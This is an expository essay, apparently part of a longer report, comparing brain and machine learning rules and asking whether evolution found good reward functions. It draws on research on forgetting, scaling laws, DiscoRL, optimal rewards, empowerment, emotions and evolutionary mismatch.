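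Hinton spent years looking for a way that the brain might do something like backpropagation. By 2023 he suspected that the brain's own method was worse. He told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us", because it held hundreds of times more knowledge than any person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections.

The comparison is less favourable to machines than it sounds, because GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than any person has read. The large model in the earlier comparison of training data was trained on about 100 words per parameter, while a twenty-year-old with 100 trillion connections has heard one word for every 500,000 connections. Storing a lot of text in limited space is a different problem from learning a lot from little experience with space to spare, and a rule that excels at one may be poor at the other. Hinton has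 good evidence that backpropagation is better at the first, but this doesn't settle which rule is better when examples are scarce.

### Learning French without losing algebra

People can usually learn something new without forgetting what they already know, but ordinary neural networks often can't. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described teaching a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. The network soon lost nearly everything it had learned about adding one, because both skills used the same connections and the second round of training did nothing to preserve the first skill.

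The problem persists in much larger systems. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a language model. When they adjusted all its parameters in the usual way, its score on a standard set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. When they changed only a small part of a special memory layer, the model learned the new facts equally well and its score fell by 11%. Engineering can therefore prevent most of this forgetting, at least when the model is learning facts.

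Networks can also get worse at learning new tasks. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in succession, each to tell apart two categories of photograph. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% early on to 77% at the end, no better than that of a much simpler network. They largely fixed this by continually resetting a few of the least useful neurons.

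Most companies avoid both problems by keeping a model's parameters fixed once customers are using it. Dupoux and colleagues argue that this leaves models poorly prepared for the real world. They argue that a bigger training set can't cover everything in advance, because rare cases never run out and conditions keep changing. A deployed model can keep written notes and read them later. Notes work well for a customer's preferences but less well for skills, which are hard to learn by reading alone.

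Human memory can hold up well for decades. Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned at school up to 50 years earlier (*Semantic Memory Content in Permastore*, 1984). Most had hardly used the language since. They lost much of it in the first few years, but what was left stayed nearly constant for about 25 years. The leading explanation is that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them, often during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them slowly alongside older knowledge.

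This protection has limits. In a 2003 study, Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested eight adults who had been born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees could not pick out Korean sentences any better than people who had grown up in France, and brain scans showed no trace of the language. They had apparently forgotten their entire first language.

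The brain still seems better at learning new things without losing old ones, but it faces different constraints from an engineered system. An engineer can store every old example and mix it with the new ones, or keep a copy of the old model. Either method solves the problem but takes more storage and computation. A brain can't be backed up, so there was strong selection pressure to protect old memories. Engineers have only recently begun to have a similar reason to protect what their systems have learned.

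### One learner or many?

Comparing the brain's learning rule with a machine's assumes that the brain has a general one. Cannell thinks it does, and calls the brain a *universal learning machine* that uses the same powerful algorithm to learn about language, physics, animals and other people. Supporters of *evolved modularity*, including Steven Pinker and the psychologist Gary Marcus, think the brain contains many specialised algorithms, each evolved for its own subject.

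Which view is right affects how good the design is likely to be. A rule that an animal uses for everything affects its survival in many ways, so selection has had many chances to improve it. An engineer who copied that rule would gain most of what the brain can do. A mind made of modules would be harder to copy but probably easier to beat, since engineers could outdo one module at a time, as they did long ago with arithmetic.

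Cannell points out that regions of cortex that normally learn to see can learn to hear if they receive different input. Mriganka Sur's laboratory did roughly the reverse in newborn ferrets, rerouting nerves from their eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Using that region, the ferrets learned to respond to lights as things they saw. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex helps with reading Braille.

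A specialised brain region can lie in about the same place in most people without being an inborn module. Readers have such a region for written words, and writing is far too recent for evolution to have built it. Its location can come from the way a general learner connects to the eyes and to the areas that handle speech. The region for recognising faces also lies in about the same place in most people, and a stroke can destroy that ability and leave most other sight intact, but this doesn't prove that the region is inborn.

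Rothschild uses AI to answer the older objection that simple learning from errors could never produce language or reasoning. He says that one mechanism, which scores an answer and nudges the system towards a better one, underlies language models, image generators and game-playing programs. These systems differ mainly in where the scores come from. A language model gets them from the next word in a text, while temporal-difference learning builds them from the learner's own later predictions. Rothschild's examples refute the claim that a single mechanism is too weak for such varied skills, but they can't show that the brain uses one.

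Byrnes proposes a compromise in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. He divides the brain roughly as Chen and Macosko do, with general-purpose learning in regions such as the cortex, and specialised parts that the genome specifies in detail in the hypothalamus and brainstem. One such part in the human brainstem responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, which makes it look like a face detector. A similar part in mice responds to a dark blob that grows larger overhead, which is usually a bird of prey. These crude detectors need very little of the genome, and they can draw a learner's attention to things that matter before it knows what they are.

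The compromise fits the evidence from mouse cell atlases and allows some specialisation within the cortex. Byrnes says nobody he knows of believes the cortex is literally uniform, and he compares its regional differences to the settings and layout an engineer chooses for a network. Those choices can matter a great deal, so an engineer who discovered the cortex's learning rule might still have much to find out before it worked well.

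### Did engineers rediscover the brain?

Cannell argues that deep learning and evolution arrived at much the same design, which suggests the design is very good. When networks train on natural images, their first layer usually learns to detect edges, as the first visual area of the cortex does. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* extends the comparison to most of the important advances in deep learning. Keeping activity within a fixed range, for example, made large networks much easier to train, and neuroscientists already knew of brain circuits that do this. Cannell compares the attention mechanism in language models to synapses that change strength quickly and temporarily. He also notes that some large networks can predict nearly all the predictable activity in parts of the visual cortex.

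Engineers knew about the brain, so a match between its learning rules and theirs is much weaker evidence of good design than an independent match would be. Cannell himself writes that engineers made progress by "directly or accidentally reverse engineering" the brain, and he says that neuroscience directly inspired the simple response curve that made deep networks practical. According to Schultz and colleagues, even temporal-difference learning originally drew on experiments with animals. Shared ancestry weakened the inference from bird brains to good design in the same way.

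Distributional learning is better evidence, since AI researchers developed it for their own reasons before neuroscientists found signs of it in mice. It is a good case of evolution and engineering reaching the same improvement, though it concerns only one component of the design.

There is another reason the edge detectors are weaker evidence than they look. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field got similar ones from a method that described photographs using as few active units as possible, without labels or backpropagation. If quite different rules produce the same detectors, the detectors reflect the many edges in photographs and are very little evidence about the rule. Likewise, a network that predicts brain activity accurately may have learned the same things as the brain in a different way.

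Engineers have also departed from the brain's design when it helped. Cannell explains that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, process a thousand steps of text at once during training, which suits graphics chips. This required removing most of the looping connections found throughout the cortex. He expected AI to eventually need some of those loops again. But if designs change to suit their hardware, the brain's design may likewise suit neurons well but be a poor fit for silicon.

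### The same kind of curve

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell also argues from the way learning slows down that the brain and deep learning are both already in the "optimal broad asymptotic complexity class". The argument considers a learner that can hold M possible explanations of the world in memory. Each new bit of data rules out about half of them, and the learner replaces those with new ones, so after T steps it has tried roughly M × T explanations. If good explanations are scattered evenly among the bad, each further improvement takes much more searching than the last. The result is a *power law*, in which error is proportional to the amount of search raised to a fixed negative power. Deep learning follows power laws, and Cannell concludes that the brain must do so too.

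That conclusion about the brain is an inference, since nobody has measured how a person's errors fall over a thousandfold increase in experience. In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort found that, for most people, gains in speed from practicing a task fit an exponential curve better than the power law psychologists had long accepted. They also found that the power law comes partly from averaging many people together.

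Even if the brain and a machine both follow power laws, we can infer almost nothing from that about which learns better. Suppose error is A × D^(−α), where D is the amount of data. To halve its error, a learner must multiply its data by 2^(1/α). The next table compares two learners whose exponents barely differ.

| Error falls to | Data needed if α = 0.10 | Data needed if α = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
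| One-half | 1,024 times as much | about 320 times |
| One-quarter | about 1 million times | about 100,000 times |
| One-tenth | 10 billion times | about 215 million times |

The learner with the slightly larger exponent needs less than a third as much extra data to halve its error, and about a fiftieth as much to cut it by 90%. These exponents are realistic, since Jared Kaplan and colleagues found one of about 0.095 for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

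The multiplier A matters as well. If two learners both have an exponent of 0.10 but one makes half as many errors at every stage, the other needs 1,024 times as much data to catch up. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) compared many networks and found that better designs usually lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Improvements of that kind would cut most of the data a learner needs but leave it in the class where Cannell places it now. People and machines can therefore share a class and still differ greatly in how much data they need.

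### Rules that machines found

Engineers who don't copy the brain's rule could also have a computer search for a better one. Esteban Real and colleagues tried this in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). They started with empty programs, changed them at random using basic mathematical operations, and kept those that learned best. The search eventually produced small two-layer networks that learned by backpropagation. Random variation and selection can therefore find backpropagation, at least on a computer, where signals can run backwards as easily as forwards.

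The most impressive result so far is DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the equation for updating an agent's predictions and behaviour. In DiscoRL, a second network, the *meta-network*, determines these updates. It takes the agent's actions, predictions and subsequent rewards as input and produces targets for the agent to move towards. Many agents learn from these targets in different games, and the system adjusts the meta-network so that its targets lead to agents that earn more reward.

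Oh and colleagues also gave each agent some predictions with no fixed meaning and let the meta-network learn how to use them. Some came to signal an upcoming large reward or change in the agent's behaviour. The learned rule used later predictions to correct earlier ones, the central idea of temporal-difference learning. But the agents also had to learn an ordinary value function, which strongly guided the search.

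The rule found by searching on 57 Atari games beat every existing rule on those games. More importantly, it worked on games that were not used in the search. It outperformed leading rules on ProcGen, a set of games whose levels change every time, and would have come third in a 2021 contest at NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. When Oh and colleagues repeated the search with 103 games and other simulated worlds, they found an even better rule, which reached about human level in a survival game called Crafter. Rules found using simple grid puzzles did much worse on Atari. The search took about 600 million steps per game, roughly what a researcher would use to test a handwritten rule three times.

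DiscoRL's results are strong evidence that the best rules people had written were not near-optimal. They are weaker evidence about the brain, because Oh and colleagues compared their rule only with other engineered ones. DiscoRL sets the targets an agent is trained towards but still relies on backpropagation to work out which connections to change, so the search didn't find a new way to solve the credit assignment problem.

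The rule also uses a lot of experience. The standard Atari test allows 200 million frames per game, which is more than 900 hours of play, while the human testers had about two hours. DiscoRL's designers searched for a rule that achieved high scores with plenty of practice. A search that rewarded quick learning might have produced a different rule.

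## What makes a good reward function, and did evolution find one?

In the games that DiscoRL learned from, the score was the reward, and the search changed only how agents learned from it. Animals have no such score, so natural selection had to produce their reward functions as well as their ways of learning, and some of those reward functions look odd. Monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles that earn them nothing, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place before they eat. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. This counts against some psychologists' suggestion that animals learn to enjoy exploring because it has led to food in the past.

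### Paying a learner to open boxes

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the reward function as a design and asked which one would make an animal fittest. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this *optimal reward problem* as a formula the following year:

r⋆ = arg max E[F(h)], with r ∈ R, e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩.

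The best reward function, r⋆, is the one that gives a learner the highest average fitness. The learner, A, could have any reward function r in R, the set that its brain could hold. It is born into an environment e, drawn from a range of possible environments with probabilities P, and spends its life trying to increase r. This produces a life history h, which has fitness F(h). E averages this fitness over environments and luck.

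The obvious candidate rewards fitness directly, for example by giving one point for each birth. If R includes that candidate, the search can always choose it, so the best reward function in R can't do worse. The experiments test whether any other reward function does better.

In the main experiment, a learner lives in a world of 36 squares, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes just after the box opens, so the learner has to open the box and eat at once. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the amount of food eaten in 10,000 steps. The boxes stay put during a life, but their corners vary between lives. The learner uses a simple form of temporal-difference learning. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the learner's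 hunger and the state of the two boxes (open, half-open or closed). The table compares the best of them with the best one that depended only on eating.

| Situation | Best reward | Best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, just opened a box, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
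| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |

The best reward function rewards the learner for opening a box, even though this improves fitness only if the learner then eats. The learner runs between the two boxes and eats from both, and the trip takes fewer than ten steps on average. A learner rewarded only for eating mostly waits beside one box until it closes, which takes ten steps. With some other reward functions, learners keep both boxes open even more of the time, but they are so busy opening boxes that they often don't eat.

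In a second version, the learners lived twice as long, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half of their lives. The learner with the best reward function played with the boxes anyway, and it ate at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared, while the learner rewarded only for eating still had to learn what the boxes were for.

A third experiment produced something like thirst. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the learner couldn't eat while thirsty. Only eating counted towards fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on eating penalized thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a lot. The best penalty was 0.04. Some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the learner seldom ate.

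These results show why evolution would favor curiosity and thirst, but not that the strengths of these drives in humans are the best possible, since nobody can compare 54,000 versions of a human life. Singh and colleagues say they are interested in which reward functions are better than others, not in absolute optimality.

### The bird that looked for worms

Given enough time, a learner rewarded only for eating would discover that water makes eating possible. The extra rewards help because lives are short and learners are limited. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this by varying how far ahead a simulated bird could plan. The bird looked for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. Its reward function could include a bonus for actions it had not recently tried in its current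 location.

The bird never needed to look more than eight steps ahead. When it could plan that far, the bonus was useless, because a reward for worms alone already led to the best behaviour. When it couldn't plan at all, it moved at random whatever the reward. In between, the bonus helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could see a worm only when standing on it and couldn't remember where it had already looked. Rewarded only for worms, it ate about one every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one every 167. The first bird presumably did worse because it planned with a faulty picture of the world and kept following the same bad plans. With the best reward function, which gave the bonus almost seven times as much weight as the worms, the same bird ate one every 13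 steps, compared with about every 9 for a bird that kept track of where it had looked.

A reward function can therefore be good for one learner and pointless for another. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner with no limits would gain nothing from goals that differ from its designer's. If so, human drives might suit human brains very well and still be a poor choice for a machine that remembers more or plans further ahead.

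### Letting rewards evolve

Singh and colleagues tried every reward function on a list, which natural selection can't do. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already let something like a reward function evolve in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their simulated creatures lived among plants and predators, and each inherited two small networks. One network chose the creature's actions and changed as it learned. The other stayed fixed for life and rated how good the current situation was. The creature learned to repeat actions that raised this rating. Creatures with useful ratings had more young, so a liking for food could evolve without Ackley and Littman programming it in. Populations that could both evolve and learn outlasted those that could do only one. Singh and colleagues point out that the creatures evolved a secondary reward, the kind an animal normally has to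 learn. In this report's terms, they were born with a value function.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), a simulation of birth and death, suggests conditions under which selection tunes rewards badly. Rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. The drift barrier would produce the same pattern in animals, since selection can't keep a drive well adjusted if small changes in it hardly affect fitness.

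Human drives also change with age, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a machine's should too. An agent received three bonuses on top of its reward for finishing a task. The first was for having any effect on the world, to loosely represent a newborn's motivation. The second was for reaching unfamiliar situations, as older infants like to do. The third was for being close to the goal, to represent adolescents' impatience. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the best strength of each bonus at five points in training.

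In one task, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square. In the other, it had to find a key in a corridor of rooms and use it to get to a ball. A score near 1 means quick success, and 0 means failure.

| Reward during training | Door and key | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Evolved (L-SHADE) | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Evolved (DE) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Evolved (CMA-ES) | 0.71 | 0.90 |
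| Evolved (xNES) | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Human-like order | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse order | 0 | 0.63 |
| Equal and unchanging | 0 | 0 |

Each figure is an average over ten training runs. The runs varied so much that the largest gain over the task reward, 0.08 on the first task, is only about one and a half times its standard error. The evolved schedules are therefore weak evidence that changing the drives helps, and two of them greatly hurt performance on the second task.

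The human-like order failed in every run, and all four evolved schedules began by favouring novelty. But equal, unchanging bonuses also failed in every run, so the order may not have been the problem. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba set the overall size of the bonuses by hand and notes that a different size might change the results. A few million steps in a small grid are also very different from a childhood, so the result provides very little evidence about whether human development is well timed.

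### Why success stops feeling good

People get used to a pay rise and then resent a colleague's bigger one. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) argue that these reactions may be the best use of a limited reward signal, although they look like poor design because they make lasting satisfaction nearly impossible.

Rayo and Becker treat happiness as a measuring instrument with two defects. The brain can produce only a limited amount of happiness, so the happiness V(y) that follows an outcome y has to lie between 0 and 1. People also can't distinguish two actions if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount, ε. Rayo and Becker then ask which V leads to the best choices.

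Suppose a woman is choosing between two trees. One yields 52 fruits on average and the other 50, each with a standard deviation of 5. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100, the trees differ in expected happiness by only 0.02, which she may not notice. Now suppose she is completely happy with 51 fruits or more and completely unhappy with fewer. The better tree makes her happy 58% of the time and the worse one 42%, so the difference in expected happiness is 0.16, eight times as large.

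Rayo and Becker prove that a sharp threshold of this kind is best. The difference in expected happiness between the best action and a slightly worse one is

∫ V(y) [f(y | best) − f(y | worse)] dy,

where f gives the probability density of each outcome. The integral is largest when V is 1 wherever the best action makes the outcome more likely and 0 everywhere else. For a bell curve, this puts the threshold between the two averages. As ε shrinks, the threshold approaches the average result of the best action, so people should be happy when they do at least as well as they could have expected.

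The threshold also has to move. If a drought cuts both yields by 20 fruits, neither tree has even a one in 10,000 chance of producing 51. The woman will be miserable whichever she picks, and her feelings won't help her choose. If conditions tend to persist from one season to the next, the best threshold in season t is what she gathered last time, ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁, which is habituation. If good and bad seasons affect everybody alike, the best threshold is what her neighbours gathered on average, ȳₜ, which is social comparison. When both are true, it is

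ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁ + ȳₜ − ȳₜ₋₁,

so she should be happy if her harvest has improved more than theirs. Laughlin's fly neurons use their limited range in much the same way, by responding most steeply to the contrasts a fly usually meets.

The derivation explains why evolution might have favoured habituation and envy, but it can't show that human happiness is near-optimal, because Rayo and Becker assume that evolution had already reached the best V. They also explain facts that everybody already knew, a practice Gould and Lewontin criticised. But one less obvious prediction is that people should mind a rich neighbour less if he has always been rich than if he has just overtaken them.

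Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), tested the idea on learning machines. Their agents' reward was a weighted sum of three parts:

w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the actual reward, Q is what the agent has come to expect from the action, and ρ is a fixed level it aspires to. The second part represents habituation, and the third represents comparison. In a small maze where the agent could find food and then stay beside it, agents that used only the comparison collected 2,097 units of food on average, while those that used only the actual reward collected 1,322. When the maze moved the agent to a random place after each meal, the averages were 772 and 383, respectively. Habituation alone made little difference in either maze, though it helped in other mazes where food was scarce or changed location.

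Comparison works because it makes an empty square slightly disappointing, so the agent comes to prefer places it hasn't tried and searches more widely. If the aspiration is too high, everywhere becomes disappointing and this benefit is lost. The best aspiration level was 0.9 in the first maze and 0.05 in the second, so a level fixed at birth would suit only some environments. Agents with many similar options were also constantly dissatisfied, and this did not improve their performance.

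The dissatisfaction isn't necessary, however. If an agent subtracts ρ from every reward, all its value estimates eventually fall by ρ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent chooses by comparing estimates, so an equal fall in all of them doesn't change its choices. An agent that used the plain reward but started with all its estimates higher by ρ/(1 − γ) would therefore behave identically. Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's reward at each moment as a rough measure of its happiness, and by that measure the second agent is happier. They mention that their ordinary agents lacked this optimistic start. Envy may have been a good solution for evolution, but an engineer can get the same benefit by giving the agent optimistic initial estimates.

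### How can a genome reward an idea?

Many human rewards are much harder to define than a box or a worm, which a program can easily recognise. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, imagines describing a theory wrongly on the podcast while the AI researcher Yann LeCun is listening. He would feel ashamed, although evolution never encountered LeCun, podcasts or theories of AI. Sutskever had told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes such high-level desires.

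Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022) that genes can't reward learned concepts directly. The neurons that come to represent a concept such as "my boss is angry" depend on a person's experience, so they differ from one person to the next and no gene can specify their location. Even engineers, who can inspect every connection in a trained network, struggle to find a particular concept in it. Turner concluded that the genome probably specifies only simple things, such as a reward for sweet tastes and a rough layout for the brain, and that people's values develop from these through learning.

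Byrnes has proposed a way round the problem, which Marblestone explains using spiders. The steering subsystem has its own crude senses. When something small and dark skitters towards the body, it triggers a flinch and counts the event as bad. Neurons elsewhere, perhaps in the amygdala, learn to predict the flinch a moment before it comes. Their input comes from the cortex, which by then has learned what spiders are. After a few encounters, these predictor neurons have learned that activity in the cortical neurons for "spider" tends to precede a flinch. If someone then says "there's a spider on your back", the predictor neurons respond and the person shudders without seeing anything. The genome doesn't have to specify which neurons represent spiders, because the predictor neurons learn which cortical activity comes before a flinch.

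Shame could work the same way. The steering subsystem might have crude inborn signs of friendliness and status, and the brain would learn which people and situations predict them. Eventually, LeCun's opinion would trigger the same response in a scientist that an elder's scowl once did. Marblestone thinks this answers Sutskever's question, but he calls it very speculative and says the next experiment is hard to name.

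Cannell's version, from *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, is called *correlation-guided proxy matching*. An inborn circuit detects a crude proxy for something important, while the cortex learns much better concepts of its own. The brain then attaches the reward to the learned concept whose activity best matches the proxy's. That concept can largely take over from the inborn circuit, whereas in Byrnes's version the crude detectors keep correcting the predictor throughout life.

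The visual preference of newly hatched chicks is a good example of such a proxy. Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found in the 1980s that chicks with no visual experience prefer objects that have something like a head and neck, and that a stuffed polecat attracts them about as much as a stuffed hen. This crude preference is enough because the first such object a chick sees is nearly always its mother, and the chick then learns what she in particular looks like.

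Humans may be an example too. People have no inborn way to recognise a brother or sister, but children who grow up together usually are siblings. In 1971 Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised on Israeli kibbutzim, where children lived in small groups from infancy. He found none between two people who had spent all of their first six years in the same group. This suggests the brain treats growing up together as a proxy for kinship. But when Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed former kibbutz children decades later, many recalled being attracted to members of their group, so social pressure may explain part of the pattern.

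Both proposals share Turner's main point that the genome can't address a learned concept directly, but they differ from his view on how reliably it can do so indirectly. If they are right, evolution could select only among reward functions that begin with crude cues, and the quality of the result depends on how well those cues match the right concepts during childhood.

A good reward function doesn't guarantee good desires either. According to *Reward Function Design*, a learner that makes complex plans generally judges them by its learned value function, not by the reward function. Training makes the two agree in familiar situations, but they diverge in unfamiliar ones.

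### A curriculum in the genes

Marblestone thinks rewards could also explain why people learn so much from so little data. AI researchers like simple training signals, such as how well a model predicts the next word. He suspects that evolution built many complicated ones, which serve different brain areas and turn on at different ages. They would act as a curriculum, for example by leading a baby to attend to faces first and speech later.

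One good argument for this view is that reward functions take up very little space in a genome. Singh and colleagues chose theirs from 54,000 candidates, each of which can be specified in only 16 bits. Even a thousand drives of that complexity would fit in 2 kilobytes, whereas a wiring list for the brain is far too big for the genome. If selection improved human learning within those limits, adjusting the rewards was one of the ways that needed the least genetic information. The many specialised cell types that Chen and Macosko describe in the steering regions are also what we would expect if this view is right.

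The cell types show that the steering system is complicated, though, but not that its complexity speeds up learning. The complexity might mostly serve to control breathing, body temperature and sex. Marblestone calls the idea a hunch. When Patel suggests that AI might instead be missing a better way of representing what it sees and hears, Marblestone replies that nobody can yet separate these questions. He mentions researchers who want to build assumptions into vision systems, such as that surfaces bound objects. This would reduce the amount of training needed, and it wouldn't require a special reward. The model trained on invented languages also supports his critics, because it became quick at learning real ones when its only training signal was predicting the next character. And if the human-like schedule in Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's study failed because of its timing, a detailed curriculum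 can also make learning much worse when it doesn't suit the task.

### One drive or many?

A long list of drives may be unnecessary if one general drive could do most of their work. The leading candidate is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes:

𝔈(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

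A is a sequence of n actions that starts in situation s, and S′ is what the agent observes afterwards. I is the *mutual information* between them, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the later observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action sequence has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

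Suppose a person can step one square in any of four directions or stand still. In the middle of a large room, she can reach any of 13 squares in two moves, so her empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. In a corner she can reach only 6 squares, which gives 2.6 bits, and in a locked cell the size of one square she has zero. A flickering television doesn't increase her empowerment, because she can't affect the flicker. This is an advantage over a simple taste for novelty, which might keep her watching it forever.

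Cannell defends empowerment as a drive in *Empowerment Is (Almost) All We Need* (2022). Whatever people want in the long run, they usually do better with health, money, knowledge and allies, which all increase the number of things they can bring about. A drive for empowerment would therefore make an agent avoid injury, explore and practise skills, without a separate drive for each. It would also give the agent a reason to stay alive, since a dead agent has no influence.

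But options are worth having only if the agent eventually uses them. Raising a child closes off many options, so an animal that cared only about keeping them open would leave no descendants. Cannell's "almost" allows for exceptions, but reproduction is a major one where natural selection is concerned.

Empowerment is also hard to calculate. With five possible moves, there are 95 trillion sequences of 20 moves. A newborn can't estimate their effects, because it hasn't yet learned what its actions do, but it can feel hungry at once. Agents can approximate empowerment once they have a good model of the world. By then they may need the drive less, because a good planner with any goal will collect useful options as a means to it. The bird that could see eight steps ahead likewise needed no bonus for exploring. Byrnes expects a long list of drives, and his case is the stronger one for animals that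 start out knowing very little.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) make a more basic objection to combining all drives into one number. They say that drives are mostly limits to stay within rather than quantities to increase. A body that is too hot, for example, gains nothing from extra food. They admit that a single formula can combine many drives, but it can't represent every kind of limit.

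Suppose an animal can either forage, which brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, or hide, which brings neither. If it must get as much food as possible while keeping its average risk to 1%, it should forage half the time. No single reward can make it prefer this mix. If the reward is food minus some penalty for risk, the animal does best by always foraging or always hiding, depending on the size of the penalty. If the penalty makes the two exactly equal, the animal has no reason to forage half the time instead of always or never.

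The mathematics is right, but it isn't obvious that evolution sets goals of this kind. An animal that dies loses the offspring it would otherwise have had, and an ordinary penalty can represent that loss. Hamidi and Deacon also cite simulations of complex, changing worlds in which agents with several competing "selves" did better than agents with a single reward. These simulations are better evidence for having many drives than the mathematics is, because they test how well agents perform rather than which goals a formula can express.

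### Are emotions a built-in value function?

Sutskever suggests that evolution hard-coded part of the human value function as emotions. If he is right, this would give people a great advantage, because a learner born with some idea of which situations are promising doesn't have to wait for rewards to find out. Ackley and Littman's creatures show that evolution can produce such a learner, at least in a simple world.

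His patient resembles one whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio made famous. In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested similar patients and healthy people by asking them to draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card, but their penalties were so heavy that players lost a net $250 over ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and had smaller penalties, so players gained a net $250. Healthy people gradually moved to the better decks. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, who also had weak emotional responses, kept choosing the bad ones. Damasio thinks healthy people avoid the bad decks because they feel uneasy as they reach for them, which is what a value function would produce.

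However, the bad decks look better at first, because the penalties come later. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, and patients with similar damage then did as well as healthy people. Their main problem may have been trouble changing their minds about a deck that had started well, rather than a lack of emotional guidance.

Turner's argument is also a problem for a detailed inborn value function. To judge that a job interview is going badly, the brain has to understand interviews, and genes can't supply that understanding. On Byrnes's account, the inborn part of shame is a crude response that belongs to the reward function, and the feeling that warns someone in advance comes from a learned predictor. Shame would then be partly reward and partly value function, and evolution would be responsible mainly for the reward part.

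Happiness fits Sutskever's suggestion worst. A value function should stay high for as long as someone's prospects are good, but people get used to good prospects. In Rayo and Becker's model, average happiness stays the same however well life goes, and only surprises move happiness away from that average. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, varied the size of rewards independently of their probability and found that people's happiness from moment to moment followed what they were learning, not how much they received. Happiness therefore seems closer to the error signal that updates a value function than to the value function itself. Fear fits his suggestion better, because it comes before the harm and lasts as long as the danger does.

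Sutskever thinks emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple. He told Patel that they still guide people fairly well in a world very unlike the one they evolved in, but that hunger is an exception where food is plentiful.

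## Where does human motivation fail, and by whose standard?

Hunger leads people to overeat where food is plentiful, but that is a failure only by some standards. Most people who develop diabetes at 60 have already raised their children, so the appetite that contributed to it may hardly reduce their inclusive fitness. But it greatly reduces their welfare and burdens whoever looks after them. A drive can therefore help spread a person's genes while making her life worse, or benefit her while harming the people around her.

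### Beetles and beer bottles

Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz's *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983) describes male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny with rows of small bumps, like a female's wing cases but far larger. Biologists call such an object a *supernormal stimulus* because it triggers an inborn response more strongly than the natural object does.

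A rule such as "the bigger, browner and bumpier, the better" works well as long as the biggest brown, bumpy thing in the desert is a healthy female. Selection could not add an upper limit to the rule until beetles met something bigger, browner and bumpier than a female. This is *mismatch*, in which a trait increased fitness in ancestral conditions but no longer does.

In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of junk food. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily. There was a small gap between what people liked and what was good for them, and it grew large when technology let them make foods like Oreos.

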